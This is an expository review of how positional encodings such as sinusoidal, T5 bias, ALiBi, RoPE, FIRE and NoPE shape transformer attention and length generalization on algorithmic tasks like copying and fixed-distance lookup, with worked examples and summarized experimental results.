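# How positional encoding shapes the algorithms transformers learn and how they extrapolate

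## How a transformer tracks order, and how extrapolation is tested

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and computes an output at every position. Its central operation, attention, compares symbols by content, without regard to their order. Most transformers therefore have a positional encoding, which is any method of giving the network information about where each symbol is in the input.

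Several such devices are in common use. Two transformers that differ only in their positional encoding can both fit the same training data perfectly and then perform differently on an input twice as long. For example, one may have learned addition in general, while the other has learned to add only numbers of up to twenty digits. Researchers study the difference mostly on small artificial tasks such as copying, addition, counting and sorting, because there they know the right answer at every length and can often trace a failure to a mechanism inside the network. They want to know whether a designer can steer a model toward the intended algorithm by choosing its architecture, and how well anyone can predict what a deployed model will do on inputs unlike its training data.

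### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single digits, and turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design.

In each attention layer the network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors for that token: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position t, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token i:

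score(t, i) = q_t · k_i / √d

Here d is the number of dimensions in a key, and dividing by its square root helps keep the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. One such set of matrices forms an attention head. A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original model), and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

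This procedure does not use word position. In both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the query for "bites" is compared with the same three keys, which gives the same three weights and the same weighted sum, so the vector for "bites" is identical. Shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way but does not otherwise change them, a property called permutation equivariance. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 language model, describes self-attention as "an operation on sets" for this reason.

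A causal mask makes attention depend on order. Models that write text from left to right learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, and they would have nothing to learn if attention could reach the answer. So the layer sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Now "bites" mixes with "dog" in one sentence and with "man" in the other. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that an unmasked layer can't use order without an encoding because it is permutation equivariant, while a causal layer is not equivariant and can do without one. Transformers with the mask are called "decoder-only" and those without it "encoder-only", and the difference matters a lot when comparing experiments.

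### The standard encodings

Almost every positional encoding amounts to a change in how the network computes the score between a query and a key, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues pointed out in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023). In the formulas below, t is the position of the attending token and i is the position of the token it attends to. The formulas omit the factor √d for brevity.

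The oldest approach is absolute encoding, which adds a vector for the position number to the token's embedding before the first layer:

h_t = e_t + p_t

In the learned version, the model learns one vector p_t for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. If a token has the embedding (1.0, 0.3) and the vector for its position is (0.2, −0.5), the first layer receives (1.2, −0.2). GPT-3 used this scheme. A model trained on only 20 positions has no trained vector for position 21, so extrapolation fails there.

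The sinusoidal version replaces the table with a fixed formula, which supplies a sine and a cosine at each of several frequencies:

p(t, 2m) = sin(t / 10000^(2m/d)) and p(t, 2m+1) = cos(t / 10000^(2m/d))

Here d is the size of the embedding and m counts the sine–cosine pairs from zero. With d = 4, position 3 gets (sin 3, cos 3, sin 0.03, cos 0.03), or about (0.14, −0.99, 0.03, 1.00). The first pair changes quickly with position and the last pair slowly. Vaswani and colleagues got nearly identical results from the learned and sinusoidal versions and chose the sinusoidal one partly because it might extrapolate to longer sequences. The formula produces a vector for position 21 or position 21,000, but the rest of the network mostly cannot make sensible use of it.

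Relative encodings drop the position number and work with the distance t − i. The T5 model adds a learned number b to each score, and it looks that number up by distance:

score(t, i) = q_t · k_i + b[bucket(t − i)]

The original T5 sorts distances between tokens into 32 buckets, each with a learned bias. Distances 0 to 15 get one bucket each, and longer distances share buckets that widen logarithmically. Distances 100 and 110 both fall in bucket 30, and everything from 128 upward falls in bucket 31. A distance of 5,000 therefore gets a bias learned in training, but that bias cannot distinguish 5,000 from 200.

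ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", is simpler still. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtracted a fixed penalty that grows in proportion to distance:

score(t, i) = q_t · k_i − m(t − i)

The slope m differs from head to head and stays constant during training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the steepest head, a token 100 places back loses 50 points from its attention score, which effectively removes it. In the gentlest head it loses 0.39, which multiplies its weight (before normalization) by about 0.68. ALiBi thus builds in a preference for recent tokens that is stronger in some heads than in others.

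RoPE, or rotary encoding, adds nothing to the score. It cuts the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(a) stands for rotation by the angle a, then for one pair

score(t, i) = R(tθ)q_t · R(iθ)k_i = q_t · R((i − t)θ)k_i

The attention score depends only on the difference between the query's and key's rotations. Suppose both vectors are (1, 0) and θ is 0.5 radians. At positions 7 and 5, they rotate by 3.5 and 2.5 radians. The difference is 1 radian, so the score is cos 1, or about 0.54. At positions 107 and 105 the difference is also 1 radian, so the score is the same. Each pair of dimensions has its own θ, so some pairs rotate faster than others. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths.

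RoPE extrapolates less well than ALiBi, even though both depend only on distance. A longer input contains longer distances, and RoPE has no default behavior for them. For example, a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.01 radians per position covers at most 0.39 radians within 40 tokens. Within 500 tokens it covers up to 4.99 radians, about four fifths of a full circle, and most of that range never occurs in training on 40-token inputs.

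Two later schemes attack this problem head-on. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, proposed FIRE, which divides the distance by the position of the query so that the result always lies between 0 and 1:

score(t, i) = q_t · k_i + f(ψ(t − i) / ψ(max(L, t))), with ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

The function f is a small neural network that learns what bias to assign, while c and the threshold L are single learned numbers. Without the logarithm, a token halfway back gets the input 0.5 whether the query is at position 10 or position 1,000. The logarithm spreads out the inputs for nearby tokens. With c = 1 and L below 10, it changes those two inputs to 0.75 and 0.90. When the query's position is below L, the divisor is constant, so the input depends only on distance. Li and colleagues added the threshold because performance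 on short texts was slightly worse without it.

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2023) keeps the existing encodings but changes the position numbers. In both training and testing, the method draws one number per token at random from a much larger range, say 1 to 2,048, and sorts them, so five tokens might get positions 12, 340, 341, 1100 and 1987 instead of 1 to 5. A network given only short inputs is therefore still trained on large positions and long distances, and it can rely only on the order of the positions. The method works with any of the encodings above, but the range must exceed the length of the longest input the model will ever receive. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) draws fractional positions instead of whole numbers. It reports correct answers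 at unseen lengths on copying, reversing and sorting, where simply continuing the position count gave almost none. Other researchers have built encodings for a single kind of task, most often arithmetic.

### How a model without an encoding recovers position

A decoder-only transformer can work without positional encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained language models this way (now called NoPE) and found them competitive with standard ones. Probes, small predictors trained on the models' internal vectors, could recover each token's approximate position. The researchers conjectured that the causal mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede the current one.

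Kazemnejad and colleagues turned the conjecture into an explicit construction. Every input begins with a special start token, and the weights of one head make all keys the same vector. The query at position t then gives an equal score to each of the t tokens it can attend to, and softmax gives each of them a weight of 1/t. The value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, so the weighted sum is 1/t. The head returns 0.25 at position 4 and 0.20 at position 5, and the feed-forward network can convert these numbers back to 4 and 5.

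A later layer can compute relative distance from the result. If the query at position t contains (1, −t) and the key at position i contains (i, 1), the dot product of these pairs is i − t. This equals an ALiBi penalty with a slope of 1, even though the network has no positional encoding.

The construction has limits on long sequences. The signal, 1/t, changes by 0.05 between positions 4 and 5, but by only about 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. The function that converts 1/t back to t also gets steeper without bound as t grows, and a feed-forward network of fixed size with the usual piecewise-linear units cannot approximate it for all t. So the proof shows that a wide enough network can track position up to any length fixed in advance, but not that a network trained on sequences of 20 tokens will count correctly at 200.

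Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of a trained NoPE model with those of models using each explicit encoding on SCAN, a dataset of simple navigation commands. The NoPE patterns were closest to those of the T5 bias and farthest from those of sinusoidal encoding and RoPE, which suggests that training tends to produce a relative encoding of position. This is compatible with the probing results of Haviv and colleagues, since the construction above derives distance from absolute position. Some positional information is present even before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) showed that position can be read from the layers of a causal transformer frozen at its random initial weights and fed random vectors, with greater accuracy in deeper layers.

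### What a test at greater length can establish

A model shows length generalization if it learns from inputs up to some length and then performs correctly on longer ones. The usual test is to train on, say, lengths 1 to 20 and measure accuracy on lengths 21 to 40.

Researchers test length generalization because accuracy at the training lengths cannot distinguish an algorithm from a shortcut. For example, a network trained to copy strings of up to 20 tokens could learn the rule "find the token just copied and output the next one", or it could learn twenty separate facts of the form "output 7 comes from input 7". Both solutions copy every string of up to 20 tokens correctly, so only a longer string can distinguish them. For this reason, *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calls length generalization a "sharp probe" of whether a transformer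 has learned an algorithm.

Success well beyond the training lengths is good evidence that a model has learned a general procedure, at least up to the length tested. Failure is less informative because it can have several causes, so it helps to consider three questions separately.

Proof is needed to show whether the architecture can express a procedure that works at every length. The NoPE construction is one example. Proof can also give a negative result: no setting of the weights can make an encoder-only model with no positional encoding reverse a string.

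Training may not find that procedure even if a proof shows that good weights exist, because other weights may fit the short examples equally well. As *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) puts it, "Existence, however, is not selection." The result can depend on the random seed, which fixes a training run's initial weights and other random choices. When Ruoss and colleagues trained models to reverse strings with randomized relative positions, the best of ten seeds reached 95.1% accuracy on unseen lengths, while the average was 77.1%. All ten runs used the same architecture and training distribution.

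A procedure learned in training can fail on longer inputs even though the model's parameters have not changed. One cause is attention dilution, in which a head scores the right token highest but gives it less attention as the number of other tokens grows. Suppose the right token's score exceeds every other score by 5. It receives 94% of the attention weight among 10 tokens but only 13% among 1,000, because the small weights on the other 999 add up. Position vectors that the model did not see in training can do similar damage.

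Much of the early work on extrapolation used perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text (lower is better). Press and colleagues trained language models on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia text and then tested them on longer inputs. With sinusoidal encoding, perplexity improved for up to 20 additional tokens, held steady until about 50 and then got worse. It kept improving for about 200 additional tokens with RoPE and about 600 with the T5 bias, though the T5 bias at least doubled the training time in their implementation. ALiBi's perplexity was best at about twice the training length and remained strong on sequences of 10,000 tokens.

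These figures show that the encoding affects extrapolation, but they are weaker evidence that ALiBi uses the longer input. Most words in ordinary text depend on nearby words, so a model that weights recent tokens heavily can score well while ignoring the rest. Kazemnejad and colleagues raise this objection, citing a 2023 study by Chi and others that reproduced ALiBi's extrapolation with a mask that cut off all tokens beyond a fixed window. Ignoring distant tokens would fail on a task such as reversing a string, where the last output depends on the first input.

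### Three comparisons and three rankings

Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore compared encodings on ten tasks with exact answers: copying, reversing, addition, evaluating polynomials, sorting, summing digits modulo 10, parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s), following chains of variable assignments, and two older datasets of commands and string operations. For each task they trained decoder-only models of about 107 million weights from scratch on 100,000 examples, with three random seeds per encoding. Training inputs had lengths up to 20 and test inputs up to 40, except on the two older datasets, which had their own length splits. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

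All five schemes were perfect or nearly perfect on most tasks within the training lengths. At longer lengths, NoPE and the T5 bias ranked best, ALiBi came in the middle, and sinusoidal encoding and RoPE did poorly. This was striking at the time because NoPE, the top-ranked model, has no added positional encoding. However, the headline figure is an average of ranks, which doesn't show how large the gaps were or whether the top model performed well in absolute terms.

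The same group later trained three larger models with 1.3 billion weights each on program code, using a context of 1,024 tokens. On files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens, the RoPE model's perplexity was 2.1 at the training length, 2.7 with 1,200 tokens of context and 252 with 1,400. With 1,400 tokens, perplexity was 2.1 for NoPE and 2.3 for ALiBi. On slightly longer files with 1,600 tokens of context, it was above 4 for both NoPE and ALiBi and above 2,000 for RoPE. NoPE's advantage therefore ended well before twice the training length.

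Ruoss and colleagues ran a larger and harder test the same year. They took 15 algorithmic tasks from an existing benchmark, trained small encoder-only models of about 250,000 weights on sequences of length up to 40, and tested them on every length from 41 to 500. For each task and encoding, they reported the best result across ten seeds and three learning rates, because they wanted to know whether an architecture could solve the task at all.

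With ordinary positions, most encodings scored close to chance on most tasks. Randomized positions raised the best score by 12.0 percentage points on average. The largest gain, 43.5 points, came on finding the missing symbol in a duplicated string, where the best ordinary encoding (RoPE) scored 56.5% and randomized relative positions scored 100%. Reversing a string improved from 62.3% to 95.1%. But the gains were uneven. Parity stayed at 52.6% and binary multiplication at 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%, and binary addition reached only 64.5%. Unfamiliar positions are evidently only one of several obstacles to extrapolation.

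A control experiment supports the explanation for the gains. When the experimenters skipped the sorting step, so that tokens received random positions in random order, accuracy fell by 15.7 points on average and returned to chance on most tasks. The model uses the order of the position numbers, and their exact values can vary freely.

NoPE did best in the first study but scored only 52.8% on both reversing and duplicating strings in this one. The results don't really conflict, because the models in this study had no causal mask, so without a positional encoding they had no access to order.

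Other reversals are harder to explain away. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) trained small causal transformers on six tasks at lengths 1 to 40 and tested them at 41 to 120. The models wrote out intermediate steps where the task had any. The table gives the share of answers with every token correct, for the best of ten seeds.

| Task | NoPE | RoPE | ALiBi | FIRE |
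|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Moving around a five-step cycle | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Reversing a string | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Duplicating a string | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Modular arithmetic | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Binary addition | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

ALiBi was the most robust here, with the best score on four of the six tasks. FIRE did best on modular arithmetic, and NoPE narrowly did best on binary addition, so the ranking depends on the task even when everything else stays fixed. RoPE came last on every task, close to the lowest possible score. None of the four solved any of the tasks. The training data cannot be the reason, because the two neural Turing machines in the same study, networks with a separate memory and movable read and write heads, found perfect solutions to all six.

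NoPE beat ALiBi in a 2023 study and mostly lost to it in a 2026 one, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to any one difference. The later models were about 400 times smaller, wrote out intermediate steps, and were tested on inputs three times the training length rather than twice. Architecture also matters. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tests a shallow recurrent model, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and NoPE again comes out ahead. On the lower of two reported scores, it reached 90.6% at lengths 11 to 19, compared with 87.1% for an encoding that repeats every two positions and 18.0% for sinusoidal encoding. At lengths 40 to 80, all of them scored 0.1% or less. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tests nine encodings at three model sizes to check whether theory can predict which tasks will extrapolate.

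## Looking a fixed distance back

The ranking of positional encodings changes from task to task, which is easier to explain using a task with only one thing to learn. Suppose a model must output the token k places back in a random sequence. The tokens' content doesn't help, so the model can succeed only by finding the right position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes heads in large language models that do much the same, concentrating their attention at one constant distance.

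*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* studies the task in a transformer with one layer, one head, no feed-forward network and a vocabulary of 20 tokens. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens and the test sequences up to 48. With k = 1, the RoPE model's accuracy, averaged over eight seeds, fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. The model with learned absolute encoding also scored 1.00 at the training lengths, but it dropped to about 0.07 on longer sequences, where guessing gives 0.05.

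### What carries over to a new length

RoPE scores depend on position only through distance, so a head that attends most to the token two places back in a sequence of 16 gives that token the same score in a sequence of 48. The attention peak can move only if one of the new distances, 16 to 47, scores higher. In the experiment none did, and average attention peaked at the right distance for every seed at every length.

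This was not guaranteed, because no training sequence contained a distance above 15. In a control experiment with k = 2, the researchers removed the softmax and used the raw scores, divided by the length, as weights. Accuracy was 0.96 on 16-token sequences and 0.07 on 48-token ones, even though the scores still depended only on distance. The head had 32 rotating pairs of dimensions and only 16 distances to fit, so training could leave large scores at distances absent from the training data. With softmax, training turned the pairs so that their cosines mostly peaked together at the target distance, and a sum of cosines that peak together is lower at every other distance.

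Learned absolute encoding has a more basic problem: it has no trained vectors beyond the first 16 positions. The later vectors keep their random initial values, or shrink if training uses weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero. In a 48-token sequence, both the last token and its target have untrained vectors, so the score doesn't favor the target. The head still attends most to a position inside the trained range. With k = 2 and weight decay, attention settled near position 13, counting from 0, which is the target only when the sequence has 16 tokens. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer input left accuracy at chance.

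A larger model, with two layers of four heads each, behaved the same way when it had to output the token three places earlier at every position. At length 48, it scored 1.00 with RoPE and 0.37 with absolute encoding. With absolute encoding, the model was right at the 16 trained positions, a third of the total, and guessed at the rest, so its score does not show partial extrapolation.

Among other relative encodings, ALiBi scored about 0.97 with k = 1 in the one-layer model but at most 0.13 with k = 2, because its penalty is always smaller for the token one place back than for the token two places back. With the T5 bias, the model could learn either distance, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on longer sequences. The T5 bias is the same for all distant tokens, so their scores stop falling with distance.

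### Attention dilution

RoPE's slow loss comes from attention dilution, and its pace can be calculated. If r is the average of exp(competitor's score − target's score), the target's share of attention in a sequence of length L is

a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

With r = 0.01, the share is 0.87 at length 16, 0.68 at length 48 and 0.09 at length 1,000. The trained heads followed this curve closely.

A smaller share of attention does not immediately cause errors, because the target can still contribute more to the output than any other token. With k = 2, the peak attention weight fell from 0.83 at the training lengths to 0.69 at length 48, yet accuracy stayed at 1.00. The decline to 0.83 in the headline result comes from k = 1, which *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* treats as a special case. With k = 1, the head scores its own position highest based on distance alone,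 rather than the position one place back, and relies on content to push attention off its own token. Its attention fades about three times as fast as with k = 2. Narrow models also degrade more, because they have fewer rotation speeds to build a sharp peak from. With 16 dimensions instead of 64, accuracy at k = 2 fell to 0.41 by length 48.

One common remedy is to multiply all attention scores by the logarithm of the length L. A competitor whose original score is μ below the target's then gets L^(−μ) times the target's weight. If μ is at least 1 for every competitor, their combined weight relative to the target's stays bounded as L grows. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor for all heads is not enough because heads need different amounts of scaling.

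Another remedy replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), the best such method scored 96.4% on a retrieval task at 256 times the training length, against 80.2% for softmax. On reversing a string at four times the training length, the best score was 96.4%, against 0% for softmax. But every method failed to sort sequences longer than four times the training length, so dilution cannot be the only obstacle.

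### The range of a fixed-distance head

RoPE can implement "attend k places back" with a single rotating pair, and the construction shows how far the rule reaches. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, analyze a pair that rotates by g radians per position. Before rotation, every key is the vector (1, 0) and every query is C(cos kg, −sin kg), an arrow of length C turned back by k steps. Let i be the position of the attending token and j the position of a token it can attend to. Rotation turns the query to the angle g(i − k) and the key to the angle gj. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so

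score(i, j) = C·cos(g(i − k − j))

At j = i − k the cosine is 1 and the score is C, the highest possible value.

A cosine also returns to 1 after every full turn. In standard RoPE the fastest pair has g = 1, and no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns, because 2π is irrational. The target therefore never has an exact rival. (Speeds that do repeat exactly are useful for recognizing repeating patterns.) But some keys come very close:

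| Distance from the target | Angle left over after full turns | Shortfall in score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.28 radians | 0.04·C |
| 44 | 0.018 radians | 0.00016·C |
| 710 | 0.00006 radians | 0.000000002·C |

A longer input brings in rivals whose scores are closer and closer to the target's, and a computer works with limited precision. Jerad and colleagues define the head's certified range as the greatest length at which the target leads every other token by enough for softmax to round their weights to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, that takes a lead of about 104 points. A scale C of about 12,000 is enough if every rival is within 43 places of the target. A rival 44 places away raises the required scale to about 660,000. At 710 places no scale is large enough, because the cosine rounds to exactly 1 and the two keys tie. For any length chosen in advance, some combination of speed, scale and precision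 works, but each combination has a finite range.

Attention can be useful without being perfect, but relaxing the requirement leads to the same kind of limit. Suppose the target has N rivals, all within N places of it, and let Δ be the smallest amount by which a rival's score falls short of the target's, as a fraction of C. Each rival's weight is then at most exp(−CΔ) times the target's, so the target receives at least 1 − N·exp(−CΔ) of the attention. For this bound to reach 99%, C must be about 950 when N is 43 and about 54,000 when N is 44.

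Real heads combine several speeds, which removes many of these near-ties. For example, a pair that rotates by 0.1 radians per position turns by 4.4 radians over 44 places, where its cosine is −0.31, well below the maximum of 1. Adding more speeds moves the remaining near-ties farther away but never eliminates them. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *WavePrune* that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, the top score nearly recurs at infinitely many distances, whatever the speeds.

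### When nearby tokens matter and when distant ones do

If RoPE provides a fixed-distance rule of limited range, it should help on tasks that depend on a nearby token. To test this, Jerad and colleagues trained five-layer causal transformers to judge whether a string ends with the symbol a, starts with a, or contains a followed directly by b. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings 41 to 500. For each run they recorded the longest perfect length, the greatest tested length up to which the model made no errors. They also tried seven values of RoPE's base, the constant that sets the spread of rotation speeds, from 10^−12 to 10^12 (the standard value is 10,000). Each figure below is a mean over 15 runs (five seeds and three learning rates).

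| Property of the string | NoPE | RoPE, standard base | RoPE, lowest to highest of seven bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a | 50.8 | 45.5 | 45.5–99.8 |
| Starts with a | 470.5 | 146.9 | 146.9–402.9 |
| Contains ab | 92.9 | 49.8 | 46.1–61.9 |

RoPE beat NoPE on the last symbol at six of the seven bases, all but the standard one. This supports the idea that rotation provides local information, but it doesn't support using the standard base. Even with the best base, RoPE was reliable only up to about length 100, far short of 500.

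On the first symbol, RoPE did worse than NoPE at every base. A likely reason is that a NoPE head gives the same content the same score at any position. In these RoPE models every dimension rotated, so the score for the same content rose and fell with distance. To find "ab", a model must both check neighboring symbols and detect a match anywhere in the string, and RoPE again did worse than NoPE at every base. Jerad and colleagues conjecture that a model with some unrotated dimensions would be able to do both, but they did not test one.

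### When the distance has to grow

Some tasks require looking back a different distance for each sequence length. If the second half of a sequence repeats the first, each token in the second half must attend 10 places back when the sequence has 20 tokens and 30 places back when it has 60.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* proves that one relative head cannot track a distance that grows with sequence length if its scores depend only on position and have a single highest peak. Suppose the peak is at distance 10. Every token with at least 10 tokens before it then attends most strongly 10 places back, whatever the sequence length. That distance is correct for a 20-token sequence but wrong for every longer one. Moving the peak only changes the length beyond which the head fails.

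Such a head cannot reverse a string, even at the training length. In a 20-token sequence with positions counted from 0, the token at position 17 must attend 15 places back, and the token at position 18 must attend 17 places back. Both tokens can attend to either distance. The head would have to score distance 15 above distance 17 for the first token and below it for the second, but it gives each distance the same score for both tokens.

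The proof requires the score to peak at some distance. If the score kept rising with distance, the head would always select the first token, so the selected distance would grow with the length of the sequence. RoPE can produce a score that keeps rising over a long but limited range, although fitting a head at the training length did not produce one.

Absolute encodings, by contrast, can help a model find a token at a fixed position but not one a fixed distance back. The researchers trained one-layer, one-head models on sequences of up to 20 tokens and tested them at length 60, where guessing scores 0.08. RoPE scored 0.87 at one place back, 1.00 at five places back and 0.10 on copying. Learned absolute encoding scored 0.08 at one place back but 1.00 when the target was always the first token. It also scored 1.00 for targets at positions 2 and 5, where RoPE was close to chance. In this implementation,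 all positions past the training range reused the last trained vector, so the absolute model did not have to use random vectors there.

The theory can also predict extrapolation without training a transformer. One fits a single head's positional scores at length 20, applies them to a longer sequence, and calculates the share of new positions at which attention would peak on the right token. Across 35 combinations of encoding and task, the predicted share was 1.00 for all six that extrapolated in practice and at most 0.36 for the other 29. But the simple rule that relative encodings extrapolate for fixed distances and absolute encodings for fixed positions did about as well, so the theory's main contribution is to explain why that rule works.

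The theory has a narrow scope because it leaves out token content and cooperation between heads. By position alone, an ALiBi head always scores its own token highest, so the theory predicts that it will fail to look one place back. A single head scored 0.18 on this task, but a model with two layers of four heads scored 1.00. The one-head ALiBi model described earlier reached 0.97 on a similar task, apparently by using content to avoid its own token. It isn't clear why one single-head model learned this solution and the other didn't. No rule based on position alone can find the previous occurrence of the current token and output whatever followed it, yet a two-layer ALiBi model scored 0.84 on this task at length 60. Addition and sorting are also outside the theory, because the right place to look depends on the tokens.

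### Changing only the distance

Lengthening an input usually adds tokens that compete for attention, and it may also put the relevant token at an unfamiliar distance. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) isolated the effect of distance by keeping every input at 256 tokens. In the task, a marker signals that the model must remember the 10 tokens before it. Random material follows, and then a second marker signals that the model must reproduce those tokens. In a harder version, the model must reproduce only the even numbers among them, in order. During training, the delay between the markers was 15 to 25 tokens. The models had eight layers with eight heads each.

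NoPE, ALiBi and RoPE all did well at the trained delays. At other delays, NoPE did best and RoPE worst. Dilution can't explain RoPE's failure, because the number of tokens stayed the same. Unfamiliar rotation angles can't explain it either, since a 256-token input already contains all the distances in the test. The argument about peaks could explain it, because a head tuned to the trained distances would attend to the wrong position when the delay changes. But Nevermann and Gros did not examine the attention patterns, so this explanation is untested.

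They also trained models on delays from 0 up to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. A wider range improved total accuracy at unseen delays, but accuracy grew more slowly than the range. Training on both versions of the task at once mostly hurt RoPE at unseen delays. It helped NoPE and ALiBi at delays moderately outside the trained range but hurt them at longer ones.

These results come from the best of five runs, because the researchers wanted to know whether an architecture could handle new distances at all. NoPE's advantage also depended on model size. Small models with NoPE struggled to learn the copying task even at the trained delays, while those with ALiBi and RoPE were much more stable.

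## Copying a string

Copying is the simplest task in which the distance to the relevant token depends on the length of the input. The model receives a start token, a string of L tokens and a copy marker, and must then output the string again and stop. If the start token is at position 0, the model is at position L + k when it is about to output token k of the copy. The token to copy is at position k, so the model must attend exactly L places back.

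### Three rules for copying

A model could find the next token to copy by an index rule, a distance rule or a matching rule. Under the index rule, it computes the index k of the current output token and reads input position k. Under the distance rule, it computes the string's length L and reads the token L places back. Under the matching rule, it takes the token it has just copied, finds the same token in the source, and outputs the token after it. The matching rule doesn't depend on position.

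Suppose the training strings had up to six letters. All three rules can copy "plane". After the model outputs "pl", the current position is 8. The index rule reads the "a" at position 3 because the model is producing the third letter, and the distance rule reads it because 8 − 5 = 3. The matching rule finds "l" at position 2 and takes the next letter, which is the same "a".

Repeated letters don't affect the index and distance rules. After copying all of "banana", the model is at position 13, and both rules lead to position 7, where the copy marker shows that the string has ended. The matching rule fails because the last letter, a, appears three times in the source, followed twice by n and once by the marker. A head that divides its attention equally among the three matches gives n twice the weight of the marker, so the model keeps adding "na" without end. Matching the last four letters instead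 of one would fix this, because "nana" occurs only once in the source.

A longer string, such as "keyboard", has the opposite effect. The index rule copies most of the word and then runs out of trained positions. The distance rule goes wrong at the first letter. It should look back eight places, and if it looks back six, the longest distance in training, the copy starts with "y". The matching rule copies the whole word, since no letter repeats and the rule doesn't depend on length.

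The limits described earlier for learned absolute encoding and for single relative heads make the position-based rules hard to learn. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer with NoPE, ALiBi or RoPE can copy every binary string of up to five tokens. A two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy strings up to a length that grows with the size of the weights, because it can first locate each token relative to the markers and then use that to find the source token. So if deeper models fail to learn a position-based rule, the cause is training rather than what the architecture can express.

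### The induction mechanism

The matching rule needs positional information only over short, fixed distances. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual circuit, which consists of two heads in different layers. At each position, a previous-token head attends one place back and stores a copy of the preceding token. In "plane", position 3 then holds its own letter, a, and a record that l came before it. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token with these records. When the current token is l, its query matches the key at position 3, and the head copies the a.

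The two heads place opposite demands on the encoding. The previous-token head must pick out one exact distance, while the induction head must recognize the same content at any distance. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, designed an encoding called Hard-ALiBi that provides for both. Some heads can attend only to the m most recent tokens, including the current one:

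score(t, i) = q_t · k_i if t − i < m, and −∞ otherwise

One head has m = 1, the next has m = 2, and so on. The remaining heads have no positional encoding and can attend to all earlier tokens.

These windows let the model recover recent tokens by subtraction. If each head weights the tokens in its window equally, the head with m = 2 returns the average of the last two tokens, and the head with m = 3 the average of the last three. Three times the three-token average minus twice the two-token average is the token two places back. With enough windows, the model can assemble the last n tokens, called an n-gram. In the next layer, a head without positional encoding then finds the same n-gram in the source and copies the token after it.

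Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy this way with an error rate no higher than the chance that the string contains a repeated n-gram. For random strings of length L over an alphabet of D letters, that chance is below L²/D^n. With 26 letters and a string of 1,000 letters, the bound is 0.084 for n = 5 and 0.003 for n = 6, so matching slightly longer n-grams lets the model copy much longer strings under the same error bound.

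They then trained transformers of about 160 million weights on random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. All copied perfectly at the training lengths. Beyond those, RoPE did far worse than NoPE and ALiBi, while Hard-ALiBi stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that RoPE's scores change more drastically at new distances, but did not test this explanation. The accuracy of two recurrent networks, an LSTM and Mamba, dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. Such networks must hold the whole string in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can attend to the string itself.

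A further test showed that the Hard-ALiBi model had learned a rule close to five-letter matching. The researchers planted duplicates in random strings by overwriting one n-gram with another from the same string. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell once they reached five. Across lengths, the model's accuracy closely followed that of a perfect five-letter matcher.

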